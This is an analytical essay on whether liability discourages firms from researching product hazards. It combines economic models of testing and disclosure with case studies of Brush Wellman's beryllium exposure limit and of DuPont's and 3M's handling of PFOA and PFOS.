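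A firm that expects not to recall a harmful product has less reason to find out whether it is harmful. Legal privilege for the research would not change this, because the research is not what exposes the firm to claims. But a firm that would otherwise withdraw the product has a good reason to investigate, since a clean result would let it keep selling. Ben-Shahar finds that this second firm's incentive to do research is right.

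Ben-Shahar therefore rejects the New Jersey Supreme Court's prediction that liability for undiscoverable dangers would encourage safety research. The court would be right under the assumptions of Shavell's model. Ben-Shahar also disagrees with the California Supreme Court's suggestion that a manufacturer has more reason to improve a product the longer it has been on sale. That would be true only if improving the product did not increase what the manufacturer owed for past sales.

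Two drug recalls support the assumption that a recall attracts claims. Ben-Shahar reports that nobody had sued over Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol before its recall in 2001, even though the label already carried a warning, and that people filed close to 15,000 lawsuits within a year of the recall. Lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx also multiplied after Merck withdrew it in September 2004. The evidence behind the recalls would probably have attracted some of these claims anyway, and neither case shows that fear of lawsuits delayed the recall.

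Ben-Shahar proposes reducing what a firm owes after a recall. If the product caused 60% of the injuries, each claimant would receive 60% of the usual damages. Courts would struggle to estimate that share, so Ben-Shahar also considers Rule 407, which keeps later safety measures out of evidence. If the rule prevented all the extra claims that a recall prompts, the firm's incentives would be right. But a recall must reach customers to protect them, and Ben-Shahar concedes that it still alerts past customers and their lawyers, who may then find other evidence.

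### Insurance against bad news

Shavell's basic model leaves out insurance, although most businesses buy it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add it and find that a firm may decline information about its risks even when the information is free. This finding holds under both strict liability and negligence, and it does not depend on a test result helping victims in court.

Imagine a small firm that does not know whether its accidents will cost an average of 10 or 90 a year, and thinks the two equally likely. An insurer charges it 50. If the firm finds out which is true, it can take more suitable precautions, which might reduce the cost to 9 or 85. Its premium would then be 9 or 85, with an average of 47. A risk-averse owner may still prefer to pay 50 for certain. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the risk of having to pay the higher premium "classification risk".

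The finding depends on what insurers can observe. In earlier work, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that information always has positive value for the policyholder if insurers cannot tell who is informed. Risk aversion also matters more for a doctor or a family business than for a large company whose shareholders spread their money over many firms.

Insurance can also weaken the effect of liability on the individuals who make decisions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors had to pay out of their own pockets, and other research that found doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves. A director with little to lose personally has less reason to order a test or fear the result. But insurers usually renew liability policies every year and can charge more after a bad claims record, so the company may still pay.

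### Rewarding firms for investigating themselves

A company that looks for wrongdoing by its own staff faces a similar problem, which Jennifer Arlen analyzed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring deters some employees from committing crimes, but when others commit them anyway, it produces evidence that prosecutors can use against the company. Suppose employees commit ten offenses a year and prosecutors detect one. If monitoring reduces the offenses to six but helps prosecutors detect three of them, the company pays three fines instead of one. Doubling the fine would double the company's loss from monitoring.

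Cutting fines for every violation would reduce this loss but also weaken the incentive to obey the law. In *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico study this trade-off for a firm that must decide whether to check for violations and whether to correct them. They show that fines can encourage both if their size depends on how hard the firm looked. Regulators often cannot observe this effort directly, so they may have to rely on signs of it, such as whether the firm disclosed a violation itself.

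Leniency would not always persuade a firm to test. In the worked example, suppose any firm that tested, disclosed the result and fixed the product owed nothing for past harm. Testing would still cost the firm 5, more than the 3.2 it expects to pay if it does nothing. The firm would test only if victims had a probability above about 0.16 of proving harm when it had not tested. A safe harbor therefore works best when the firm already has reason to fear that others will find the hazard.

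A duty to disclose can also discourage firms from investigating. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, start with firms that are not liable for harm. Mandatory disclosure helps these firms' customers choose, but firms acquire more information if they can keep bad results to themselves, so voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

In the working paper version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) report the same trade-off under negligence. Under strict liability, they find that firms do not mind revealing a risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Customers who expect full compensation have little reason to pay less for a riskier product. This result again depends on customers being able to prove their claims. If disclosure raises their chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.9, the firm has a strong reason to stay silent.

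Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information before a sale, and favors mandatory disclosure for sellers. A seller may pay for a test just to charge more if the result is good, which takes money from the buyer without improving the product. The case for letting a firm keep bad results secret is therefore stronger when the firm can use them to prevent injuries and has enough reason to do so.

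### Can customers treat silence as bad news?

Economists also have an argument that sellers should not benefit from staying silent about their test results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose three sellers have tested their products and found expected harm of 0, 10 and 20 per customer. Buyers know that the sellers have results but haven't seen them. If all three stay silent, buyers assume the average, 10. The seller with the safest product therefore gains by publishing its result. Buyers then assume an average of 15 for the other two, so the seller whose result is 10 publishes as well. Only the seller with the worst result stays silent, and buyers can infer that its expected harm is 20.

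If buyers reasoned like this about untested products too, firms would have to test to avoid suspicion. The argument fails when buyers cannot tell whether a seller has tested. Suppose that 20 of 100 firms have hazardous products, and that half of the hazardous group and half of the safe group run a test. The 40 firms with clean results announce them. Of the 60 silent firms, 10 know that their product is hazardous and another 10 have a hazardous product but don't know it. A buyer who hears nothing from a firm should estimate the chance of a hazard at one in three, up from one in five. If only 5 firms in 100 had tested, silence would barely change the estimate, so firms can most easily avoid testing without raising suspicion where testing is rare.

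Buyers must also notice that information is missing, and they are unlikely to notice if they assume that products are safe. The seller with the middling product has another reason to stay silent if publishing a risk of 10 would help its past customers sue.

### What models cannot show

These calculations cannot establish what a real firm believed about its chances in court. With the same product and the same test, the firm in the example tests if it thinks the probability that harm could be proved without a test is 0.6, but not if it thinks the probability is 0.4. At 0.1, it would not test even if a bad result had no effect on claims over past sales. A firm that did not test may therefore have faced a large admission cost or none. The models also treat the firm as one careful decision-maker, but in a real company the person who rejects a study may never have thought about litigation.

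The models make different predictions, which researchers can check. In Shavell's strict liability model, larger awards never make a firm less willing to test, and past sales do not affect its decision. If victims need the firm's own results to prove harm, larger awards can reduce testing, and a firm should be more reluctant to study an old product than a new one with the same suspected hazard. In that case, a law that forgave past harm should increase testing, but only among firms that thought someone else might eventually prove the harm.

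## What the beryllium company's files show

Brush Wellman, an Ohio company now called Materion, has long been the leading US producer of beryllium. When people with beryllium lung disease sued it, their lawyers obtained internal memos through discovery. In some of these, executives who were still deciding what to say about the safety limit discussed how a stricter one would affect the company's defense in court. Michaels and Monforton draw on the memos in *Beryllium's 'public relations problem'* to argue that the company kept defending the old limit long after the evidence had turned against it.

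### How the limit came about

Manufacturers of fluorescent lamps began using beryllium in the 1930s, and dozens of their workers soon developed acute inflammation of the lungs. Doctors disagreed about the cause. According to *The Riddles of Beryllium*, a history from AIHA, the professional association of industrial hygienists, the U.S. Public Health Service declared beryllium non-toxic in 1943 and blamed fluoride compounds in the same plants. In 1946 researchers described a second illness among lamp workers, now called chronic beryllium disease, which could appear years after a person last breathed the dust. *Decades of risk*, Roe's opening article in a 1999 Toledo Blade series (republished in 2012), reports that the disease has no cure and eventually kills about a third of patients.

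The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built US nuclear weapons and bought most of the country's beryllium, needed an exposure limit for its suppliers. Merril Eisenbud, who ran its health and safety laboratory, agreed on one with a medical consultant in the back of a taxi in 1948. Borak (2006) explains their reasoning in *The Beryllium Occupational Exposure Limit*. They had no data linking dust levels to disease, so they assumed that beryllium was as toxic, atom for atom, as heavy metals such as lead and mercury. A beryllium atom weighs about a twentieth as much, so a given weight of dust contains about twenty times as many atoms. They divided the heavy-metal limit by twenty to get roughly 5 micrograms per cubic meter of air, then lowered it to 2 because the chronic disease was so serious. Roe compares 2 micrograms per cubic meter to a pencil tip's worth of dust in a six-foot-high box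 the size of a football field.

The AEC adopted the limit in 1949, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) extended it to private industry in 1971. The limit seemed to work, since the acute disease almost disappeared and the chronic disease became much rarer among people hired after 1949. Borak notes that most plants probably did not meet the limit until 1960 or later, and that many still exceeded it often. Because few new cases appeared anyway, some experts thought the limit was stricter than necessary.

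But by 1975 a national registry had recorded at least 36 cases among workers who started after 1949. People had also fallen ill after washing workers' clothes, delivering milk near a beryllium plant or tending graves beside one. Roe cites a 1958 AEC report in which officials recognized that some workers might become ill when exposed to levels below the limit, and called this an acceptable risk because so few people were involved.

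In 1974 the Japanese producer NGK told American companies and agencies about five workers who had developed the chronic disease at exposures below 2 micrograms. Borak gives two good reasons for doubting the measurements. NGK had placed its samplers around the work area instead of near workers' faces, where the dust is usually thicker. The Japanese reports also described 27 cases of the acute disease, which requires far higher exposures. British and American reports in the 1980s had similar weaknesses. For the American report, investigators measured the dust at a metal refinery in 1983, but four of the five patients had worked there between 1964 and 1977.

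A blood test let doctors find many more cases. Chronic beryllium disease is an immune reaction, so a laboratory can mix a worker's white blood cells with beryllium salts and see whether the cells multiply. If the cells do, the worker is "sensitized" and may develop the disease. Researchers had worked on early versions of the test since the 1970s. In the late 1980s, doctors began combining an improved version with lung tissue samples and found disease in people without symptoms. In later surveys, between 0.9% and 9.9% of workers exposed to beryllium were sensitized, including clerks and security guards. One study found that 6% to 8% of sensitized people developed the disease each year.

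### What executives wrote about lawsuits

In 1986 Brush's senior officials spent two days at a hotel near Cleveland planning how to protect the company from "adverse medical, legal, public relations or legislative consequences". According to the Toledo Blade, they decided to expand safety programs and training and to counter studies they considered inaccurate. In a January 1987 memo, the retired executive Martin Powers and the medical director Otto Preuss proposed a textbook. Brush would pay for it and the two men would write most of it, but a university or medical group would publish it to make it credible. They complained that customers cited existing research as a reason not to buy beryllium and that regulators cited it to justify costly rules. They do not mention lawsuits in the published extracts.

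Lawsuits appear in the files in 1989, as more workers fell ill and sued. By then Eisenbud, who had helped choose the 2 microgram limit, was a consultant to Brush. In a presentation that September, a vice president, R. H. Rozek, reported that Eisenbud "did not feel that he could defend the 2 microgram standard any longer". In the same presentation, Rozek called keeping the limit "fundamental to successfully defending against any product liability litigation".

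Rozek presented a health and safety plan to the board in June 1991. It called for using legal means to defeat "unreasonably restrictive" standards and for resisting any attempt to tighten the 2 microgram limit. The plan described the limit as safe and as "fundamental to our product liability defense".

Rozek probably had failure-to-warn claims in mind. As long as experts accepted that the limit protected workers, Brush could argue that a customer's employee had fallen ill because the customer let too much dust into the air. If the limit did not protect workers, the employee could argue that Brush should have warned of this.

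These memos are unusually direct evidence that a firm foresaw the legal cost of an admission, but weaker evidence that this cost changed what it did, because Brush already had other reasons to oppose a lower limit. When OSHA proposed halving the limit in 1975, the agency's main concern was cancer. In a 1977 document, Brush predicted that if regulators treated beryllium as a carcinogen, its use would shrink until the industry was no longer viable. Brush would have had this fear of losing customers even if nobody could sue.

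The two fears were sometimes hard to separate. In 1992 a committee of scientists, which Brush had helped create and largely funded, discussed cancer as a "public relations and marketing problem". The committee then invited a Brush lawyer, who warned that lawsuits would follow if people came to believe beryllium caused lung cancer, even if the belief had no scientific basis.

The government also wanted the metal. Roe reports that in 1979, after the only other US supplier stopped making it, the Energy Department agreed to pay Brush 35% more and to try to persuade OSHA to drop its proposal. Brush acknowledges the price increase but denies that the government accepted exposures it knew to be unsafe. In *An Exploratory Study of Beryllium and UK Soft Touch Regulation*, Watterson and Beck (2022) find that British officials and scientists also played down the metal's dangers, and attribute this mainly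 to commercial and defense interests. This suggests that a country can be slow to regulate beryllium without American tort law, though it does not rule out liability as a cause, because sick workers brought claims in Britain too.

### Why no sick worker could disprove the limit

In December 1991 Brush's in-house lawyer, John Pallam, drafted an answer for executives to give if anyone asked whether the company still considered the exposure limit reliable. They were to say that decades of experience had shown workplaces below the limit to be safe, and that in most cases the company could point to an accident or other event that had exposed the sick employee to more than the limit. In the remaining cases it had found no such event, but "we also cannot say that there was not excessive exposure".

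Michaels and Monforton call the company's reasoning circular. When a worker became ill, the company assumed that the worker must at some point have breathed more than 2 micrograms, and then concluded that nobody became ill below that level. No sick worker could therefore count as evidence against the limit, however low the recorded exposures.

It was often plausible that an individual worker had been exposed above the limit at some point. Brush says that by the late 1980s, 94% of its test results were below the limit of 2 micrograms. A worker who exceeded the limit on the other 6% of days would do so about 15 times in a 250-day working year. Borak also concludes that researchers could almost never rule out an unrecorded high exposure. But being unable to rule out an overexposure is not evidence that one occurred, let alone that the limit is safe.

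Comparing groups of workers was a better approach. If the limit protected people, disease should have been very rare in workplaces where the dust was almost always far below it. In a 1998 letter, the head of OSHA cited a study of machinists, 90% of whose samples contained less than 0.01 micrograms of beryllium per cubic meter, too little to detect. The letter put their risk of chronic beryllium disease at 94 in 1,000. Some of them may have had brief high exposures. But by then, anyone defending the limit had to attribute all of the disease to rare peaks, and in that case a limit on average exposure was not protecting workers.

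### From "the limit is safe" to "not enough is known"

Brush changed its public position gradually and not very consistently. In 1995 it told employees and customers that it was "uncertain" whether people exposed only below the limit could become sensitized or ill. Yet in January 1997 its director of environmental health and safety told an Energy Department forum that the company knew of no scientific evidence that the limit was not protective. The director acknowledged "sporadic reports" of disease below the limit, but said Brush had examined each one and found it unsound.

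The Energy Department, which had taken over the AEC's weapons work, proposed stricter protection for its own workers in December 1998. At a hearing two months later, a Brush representative no longer argued that the existing limit prevented disease, but pointed to research on the size, number and surface area of beryllium particles, which might provide a scientific basis for a new limit. Brush then organized a scientific conference with the consulting firm Exponent. According to the resulting paper, it was difficult to identify a single new limit, and a series of limits might need consideration within three or four years.

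Michaels and Monforton argue that this position could help Brush in court as well as delay regulation. If nobody knew how to prevent the disease, the company could hardly have told customers how. But more research was needed. In 2008 a National Research Council committee concluded that it was still impossible to estimate an exposure level likely to prevent sensitization and disease. Brush was wrong to treat uncertainty about the ideal limit as a reason to keep one that was clearly too high.

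In December 1999 the Energy Department set an "action level" for beryllium of 0.2 micrograms, at which its facilities had to take protective measures. Borak points out that the department left its exposure limit of 2 micrograms unchanged, though some accounts describe the lower figure as a new limit.

In 2006, 17 years after Eisenbud's warning, Borak conceded in a review funded by Brush that the 2 microgram limit no longer seemed sufficient. Borak attributes the change mainly to medical progress. On this account, the older research showed that people rarely or never developed obvious disease below the limit, and the blood test later revealed sensitization and early disease that doctors previously could not detect. This supports Brush's claim that the science changed in the late 1980s, but it does not explain why the company took so long to accept the change.

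OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Beryllium and Beryllium Compounds* (2015) proposed cutting the legal limit from 2 to 0.2 micrograms. The agency estimated that the full proposal would eventually prevent 96 deaths and about 50 non-fatal illnesses a year, at an annual cost of about $38 million. OSHA adopted the lower limit in January 2017, and it was still in force in 2025.

The estimate suggests that the delay led to many deaths, but Brush did not cause the delay alone. The Energy Department's weapons offices had resisted a stricter rule in the 1990s because they wanted to spend the money on weapons. OSHA had promised to issue a new standard by September 2001, then dropped the commitment under a new administration and asked for more information. Nobody can say how much sooner the limit would have fallen if Brush had accepted Eisenbud's advice in 1989.

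### The company's reply

Brush Wellman rejected the Blade's accusations in a booklet, *A Chronicle of Reckless Reporting*. It says that the company posted its dust measurements in its plants, warned employees about the disease and believed for decades that the limit was safe. Many experts agreed that the limit was safe. In 1987, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency reported no adverse effects in industries that met it.

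The reply also denies that Brush hid the Japanese cases. Before NGK's visit in 1974, Brush recommended that NGK present its findings to OSHA and other government agencies, and NGK did so. This is a good answer to the charge that Brush kept the report from regulators. The booklet cites Eisenbud's support for the limit in 1977 and 1983, but by 1989 Eisenbud had changed his position.

Brush's account of its research is more persuasive. In 1979 the company gave an early version of the blood test to 571 workers at its plant in Elmore, Ohio, and 88 in Delta, Utah. It tested the Delta workers again in 1982, but considered the results inconsistent and unreliable. In 1992 it began using an improved test at its plant in Tucson, Arizona, and brought in a team led by Kathleen Kreiss, a researcher at an independent medical center, to study the results.

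Kreiss's team published findings that were bad for the company. In Tucson, 14.3% of machinists were sensitized, compared with 1.2% of other employees, although the machinists' exposures were largely within the legal limit. At Elmore, 9.4% of the workers tested were sensitized or had the disease. In 1996 Brush let Kreiss tell its Elmore workers that the limit might not protect them. Two years later it signed a research agreement with the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which Kreiss had since joined. Even Michaels and Monforton call that partnership productive. NIOSH's *Beryllium Research Highlights* (2008) shows that the partnership was still reporting results a decade later.

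A company determined not to know would hardly have paid for this work. Brush may have done so because refusing to look would no longer have protected it. The Energy Department was screening its own workers in the 1990s and had found several hundred people with sensitization or disease by the middle of the decade. Brush had less to lose from its own tests once others were likely to find the hazard anyway, like the floor sealant company that expected university researchers to publish the same finding. It could also use the results to identify dangerous jobs, and it later required respirators in production areas and separated parts of its plants to stop dust from spreading.

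In 1999 the booklet still said there was no "scientifically sustainable evidence" that the limit failed to protect workers. So Brush was paying for research and publicizing the results while refusing to draw the obvious conclusion from them.

### Guidotti's argument about room to turn around

In *Corporate behaviour in the regulation of beryllium*, a commentary printed with Michaels and Monforton's chapter, Guidotti accepts that the old limit was inadequate. To explain the company's behavior, Michaels and Monforton emphasize its financial interests, but Guidotti suspects that its leaders mostly believed what they said. Few people can bear to think that they are causing suffering, and these executives had colleagues and technical staff who could give them reasons to think they weren't. During the Cold War they could also tell themselves that the country needed the company to stay in business.

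Guidotti then argues that admitting error became harder for Brush over time. In 1983, when the first reports of disease diagnosed with the blood test were published, Brush could have accepted the test and shown that it was being careful. But experts still disputed the test, so waiting for more evidence was reasonable. As the evidence improved, the number of sick workers also grew, and accepting the test would have been close to admitting that the company had stalled and allowed further cases. Brush therefore had more reason to resist changing course even as the scientific case for doing so grew stronger. Guidotti concludes that Brush could never have changed direction without incurring what it considered an unacceptable penalty.

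Suppose ten people a year fall ill at exposures below the limit. A company that admits the problem after one year has ten cases to answer for. After fifteen years it has 150, and it also has to explain to a jury why it waited. In the worked example of a safety test, the harm already done was a fixed sum, but here the company adds to its liability for past harm each year it waits. At every point, waiting another year may seem cheaper than admitting the problem, even if admitting it at the start would have been cheapest.

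This account fits the memos of 1989 and 1991 well, but Guidotti's claim that there was never a suitable moment is harder to accept. In 1991 the Energy Department began work on a lower limit for its own workers. Brush could have cited the new medical evidence and supported the lower limit without saying that its earlier position had been unreasonable. In 1995 the company told employees and customers that the existing limit might not be safe, and it survived that partial admission.

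The executives' beliefs are also difficult to know. Guidotti concedes that assuming they were honest is "problematical", and Eisenbud's warning makes it less likely that they sincerely trusted the limit after 1989. They may have persuaded themselves that Eisenbud was wrong, but Rozek's presentation does not explain how.

Guidotti proposes that the law give companies occasional chances to change course. It could forgive some past liability, reduce punitive damages, and define both how much investigation is enough and how much evidence obliges a company to act. If executives let such a chance pass, shareholders could sue them for exposing the company to avoidable losses.

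Guidotti's example is the tobacco company Liggett, which broke with its industry in 1996. Guidotti says it settled lawsuits and accepted that smoking is addictive because it saw an opportunity to reduce its legal risk, not because it wanted to do the right thing. Liggett shows that a company can reverse a position it has held for decades if the terms are good enough. But those terms came from a settlement with the people suing it, not from a law forgiving past harm. Liggett may also have got a better deal by settling before its rivals. Brush could not have gained that advantage because it was the only major US producer of beryllium metal.

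One objection to forgiving liability is that it excuses harm. A worker who can no longer breathe without oxygen would lose the right to compensation so that the company could change its position without fear of being sued. Guidotti admits that letting bad companies escape is morally unattractive, but argues that it might still do the greatest good for the greatest number. That depends on what the company does in return. If Brush had accepted a stricter limit ten years earlier, many later workers might have avoided the disease. But companies that expect forgiveness have less reason to be careful, and more reason to delay an admission until someone offers them a deal.

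Public compensation could answer part of the objection. Guidotti says that the federal program for Energy Department contract workers largely did what the proposal recommends, but files from the U.S. Department of Labor (2004) suggest a more complicated arrangement. Although the program covered work at the Elmore plant, the department told a former worker who had also sued Brush to report whether the suit had been dismissed or settled, and the amount of any settlement. The program also came after the Energy Department's 1999 rule, so it cannot show whether an earlier offer would have persuaded Brush to accept that the limit was unsafe.

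### How the lawsuits ended

Brush won several prominent cases. In one, brought by four workers at the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, the jury found that Brush had not been negligent and had not conspired with the government to hide the dangers of beryllium (Sutcliffe, 2001, *Colo. Jury Finds for Brush Wellman in Beryllium Suit*). Another 47 claims against the company were still pending.

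Seven current and retired construction workers sued Brush on behalf of 4,000 to 7,000 people who had worked at the Elmore plant. They sought punitive damages and payment for medical monitoring. According to ENN's *Judge Rules Against Elmore, Ohio, Workers in Toxic Beryllium Dust Case*, the Ohio Supreme Court ruled against them, noting that several questions would need separate answers for each worker. These included whether Brush had owed the worker a duty and whether the worker had sued too late. The ruling made it harder for workers to sue together, but did not decide whether Brush had harmed any of them.

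Jones Day's *Brush Wellman obtains affirmance of summary judgment by Third Circuit* (2010), an announcement by the company's law firm, describes a Pennsylvania case that the blood test decided. The claimant wanted medical monitoring after exposure to beryllium, which under Pennsylvania law required proof of a substantially increased risk of disease. The trial court dismissed the claim because the claimant was not sensitized, and a federal appeals court agreed. Brush therefore had some reason to want a reliable test, since a negative result could help it win even though a positive one could help a worker sue.

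In its *Form 10-K* for 2009, an annual report to investors, the company said it did not expect pending litigation to do it material harm. These outcomes leave out any private settlements by Brush, but they suggest that the legal danger may have been smaller than executives feared in 1989. Alternatively, the company's strategy may have worked. The 2 microgram limit was still the law when the Colorado jury reached its verdict, and jurors may have been reluctant to condemn a company for trusting it.

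### Which decisions the files explain

The best-known files come from lawyers for sick workers, who looked for documents that would help their clients. Michaels and Monforton obtained some of their evidence from those lawyers, and Michaels had also led the Energy Department's work on the 1999 rule that Brush opposed. A few incriminating sentences from a large company's files may not represent what most of its managers thought. Brush's booklet is selective too, since the company wrote it to defend its reputation.

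Some relevant files may never have become public. The Toledo Blade's *Brush lawyers accused of knowing about fraud* (1999) describes a former electrician's suit in Arizona, where Brush withheld records under attorney-client privilege. The electrician's lawyer argued that the privilege did not apply because Brush had used its lawyers to further a fraud. Brush called the theory "preposterous", and the court had not ruled when the article appeared. Watterson and Beck similarly warn that officials may have withheld important papers from British archives or destroyed them.

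The surviving files show most clearly what Brush was willing to tell others. According to the electrician's lawyer, a customer told Brush in 1977 about a worker who had become ill at exposures below the limit, and Brush passed the information to an outside attorney. A few weeks later, that attorney represented the company at OSHA's hearings on beryllium. In its final statement to OSHA, Brush said that if such cases existed, "they would long since have been recognized". Brush denied concealing evidence and said that most scientific opinion at the time supported the limit. It also said that NIOSH later found exposures above the limit at the customer's plant. Even so, OSHA could have judged the case for itself if Brush had mentioned it.

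There is less evidence that fear of lawsuits changed what the company recorded. Executives wrote down Eisenbud's doubts and their own legal strategy in documents that later reached the workers' lawyers. The company asked a lawyer to draft its answer about the limit and claimed privilege over other records, but neither act shows that employees avoided writing things down.

The evidence mostly suggests that Brush did not avoid looking, because it paid for blood tests and allowed outside researchers to publish the results. The most suspicious period is the decade between its 1982 and 1992 tests. Brush says it waited because the early test was unreliable, and outside experts also doubted the test for much of that time. Michaels and Monforton do not cite any memo in which Brush rejected another round of tests because the results might help people sue.

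## Missing tests and withheld results in the chemical industry

Brush Wellman's files cannot show how often companies leave their products untested, but several researchers have tried to count the chemicals that nobody has studied. They found a very large gap in testing, though not what caused it. The files of 3M and DuPont show that outsiders may think nobody has tested a chemical when its makers have been testing it for years, so these counts may be too high.

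### How many chemicals lacked data

Wagner's evidence that manufacturers choose ignorance begins with a 1984 study by the National Research Council. The council estimated that about 80% of the 48,523 chemicals then in commercial use, excluding drugs, pesticides, cosmetics and food additives, had no toxicity information. The share was 78% for chemicals produced at a million pounds a year or more and 76% for those produced in smaller amounts, so companies had not concentrated their testing on the chemicals they made most. About a third of the existing tests were inadequate.

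In 1998 the EPA looked at roughly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in very large volumes. It found no public toxicity information for nearly half of them and a full set of basic data for only 7%, according to Lin's *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (2010). The manufacturers' trade association put the share with full screening data at 47%. A voluntary testing program followed, but Lin reports that it left significant gaps.

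Wagner also collected new data on 43 chemicals. The starting point was a list of chemicals whose releases factories must report under a 1986 right-to-know law. Wagner selected 109 for which the EPA had too little information to rate their potency for any of five kinds of harm, then dropped 66 because their names made database searches unreliable. For each of the remaining 43, Wagner counted the patents that mentioned it, the laboratory and human studies of its effects, and the published court opinions in which somebody claimed it had harmed them.

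There were typically between ten and a thousand patents for every toxicity study. The number of patents had almost no correlation (0.09) with the number of long-term animal studies, so companies were finding new uses for these chemicals without anyone studying them more closely. But Wagner had deliberately chosen chemicals that little was known about. Mentioning a chemical in a patent also takes much less effort than running an animal study.

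The numbers of court opinions and epidemiological studies had a correlation of 0.94, which Wagner considers compelling evidence that the law penalizes research. The correlation could also mean that lawsuits lead to research. Wagner cites work on the morning sickness drug Bendectin which found that mass lawsuits attracted scientists and funding. University and institute researchers wrote 95% of the human studies of the 43 chemicals, so these studies reveal little about manufacturers' choices. Animal studies are a better guide, since a manufacturer can easily commission or refuse one, but their number had no apparent relationship to the number of court opinions. Wagner calls this puzzling and concedes that there was no way to prove that tort rules make manufacturers avoid learning about hazards.

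Legal requirements to test seem to explain more of the gap. In the 1984 study, only 25% of drugs and 38% of pesticides had no toxicity information, although their makers also face lawsuits. The European Union's REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, bars companies from making or importing a tonne or more of a chemical a year unless they register it and supply safety data. This rule, known as "no data, no market", requires more data for larger volumes. Before REACH, Europe had a similar shortage of data, even though mass injury lawsuits were much rarer there than in the United States. American tort law is therefore unlikely to be the main reason so many chemicals went untested.

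The 2016 reform of the Toxic Substances Control Act did less than REACH. It required the EPA to assess chemicals already on the market, starting with those that might pose the greatest risk, but did not require a minimum set of tests for every chemical. The size of the remaining gap in testing is uncertain, partly because the EPA's list includes many chemicals that companies no longer sell. In 2019 the agency reported that fewer than half of the roughly 86,000 chemicals listed were still in commercial use.

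All these counts can miss tests that companies kept secret. Wagner thought widespread secret testing was unlikely, because manufacturers had seen what happened to firms caught with incriminating research. But DuPont and 3M did a lot of testing that the public knew nothing about.

### What DuPont and 3M looked for

DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, to make Teflon, starting in 1951 at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. For the first fifty years it bought the chemical from 3M, which also used a close relative, PFOS, in the fabric protector Scotchgard. Both chemicals persist in the environment and build up in human blood. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use internal documents that came out in litigation to reconstruct what DuPont knew. They also rely heavily on a book by Robert Bilott, the lawyer who sued the company, so their account may favor the claimants.

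Like Brush Wellman, DuPont was willing to investigate the risks of a chemical it used, PFOA. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and a year later DuPont's laboratory reported eye damage in rats and deaths in dogs. In 1981 3M told DuPont about a study in which the fetuses of exposed rats developed eye defects. DuPont's scientists judged the study valid, so the company monitored pregnant employees and found PFOA in blood from their umbilical cords. In 1984 it quietly sent employees to collect tap water from their homes and other places near the plant, and found PFOA in it.

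Minnesota Public Radio (2005) reported that 3M's studies tended to cover male plant workers rather than pregnant women, workers' children or people living nearby. 3M may have focused on plant workers simply because a company can easily follow its own workers and they often have the highest exposures.

DuPont also changed its exposure guideline and its testing laboratory in ways that made the results look better. Its guideline for community exposure had been 1 part per billion. Shapira and Zingales report that the company raised it to 150 when tests showed higher levels. DuPont also switched from its own laboratory to an outside one whose raw results were about half as high. The outside laboratory might have been more accurate, but that would not justify raising the guideline.

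DuPont came closest to choosing not to know in 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA further. Executives eventually refused, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". Nothing in the beryllium files links a decision against research so directly to lawsuits. DuPont's executives may have feared creating evidence, or they may have seen no reason to pay for the study until a lawsuit forced them to. Waiting could also have made it easier to keep the results out of discovery.

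### What DuPont wrote down

The evidence that fear of lawsuits changed DuPont's records is stronger. An in-house lawyer held workshops on how to avoid creating a paper trail about PFOA. In 1994 the company numbered the copies of a memo about the chemical's effects and required recipients to return them for shredding. A company worried only about trade secrets would have had little need for workshops on what not to write about a health hazard, although numbered copies can protect trade secrets and many companies teach their staff to write carefully.

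These precautions did not work well. The lawyer who ran the workshops also discussed PFOA in candid emails to friends and family, apparently without realizing that the company's servers stored them. Shapira and Zingales say the emails helped the residents' class action survive DuPont's attempts to have it dismissed, and later helped claimants win punitive damages.

### What the companies told others

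After the 1981 rat study, DuPont moved its female employees out of the PFOA unit. It did not tell public authorities or nearby residents what it had learned about the risk in pregnancy, and in 1984 it did not warn residents that PFOA was in their water. Its reports to regulators used several names for the chemical, including APFO, FC-143 and C8, which made the reports hard to connect.

According to the *EPA PFAS Timeline* from EWG, an environmental advocacy group, Bilott gave the EPA secret DuPont documents in 2001. The agency filed two complaints against the company in 2004. EPA (2013) says that DuPont handed over another 41 boxes during settlement talks that winter, without conceding that the law required it to. Some of the information in dispute concerned ten people who lived near the plant and had reportedly drunk from private wells close to DuPont's landfills.

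DuPont settled with EPA in December 2005. Seven of the eight counts concerned failures to report substantial risks. DuPont paid $10.25 million and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA called the penalty by far the largest it had ever obtained in a civil administrative case. The maximum fine would have been about $300 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

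DuPont said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). In ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*, the company said the settlement closed the matter "without any admission of liability". Companies had to report only substantial risks, and seven pregnancies were too few to prove anything, but DuPont had taken the risk seriously enough to move the women. It is hard to see why it thought it did not need to tell the EPA.

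3M learned in 1978 how poisonous PFOS could be, when it stopped a study after 20 days because all the exposed monkeys had died. According to EWG's timeline, the company alerted the EPA in 1998 that PFOS builds up in blood, and sent it more toxicity studies in 2001. 3M later audited 28 of its business units and facilities under an agreement with the EPA, and disclosed violations of the Toxic Substances Control Act. In 2006 it paid $1,521,481 for 244 counts, according to Environmental Protection's *3M To Pay $1.5 Million Penalty For TSCA Violations* (2006). 3M neither admitted nor denied the counts, and the EPA reached its own conclusion on only ten of them.

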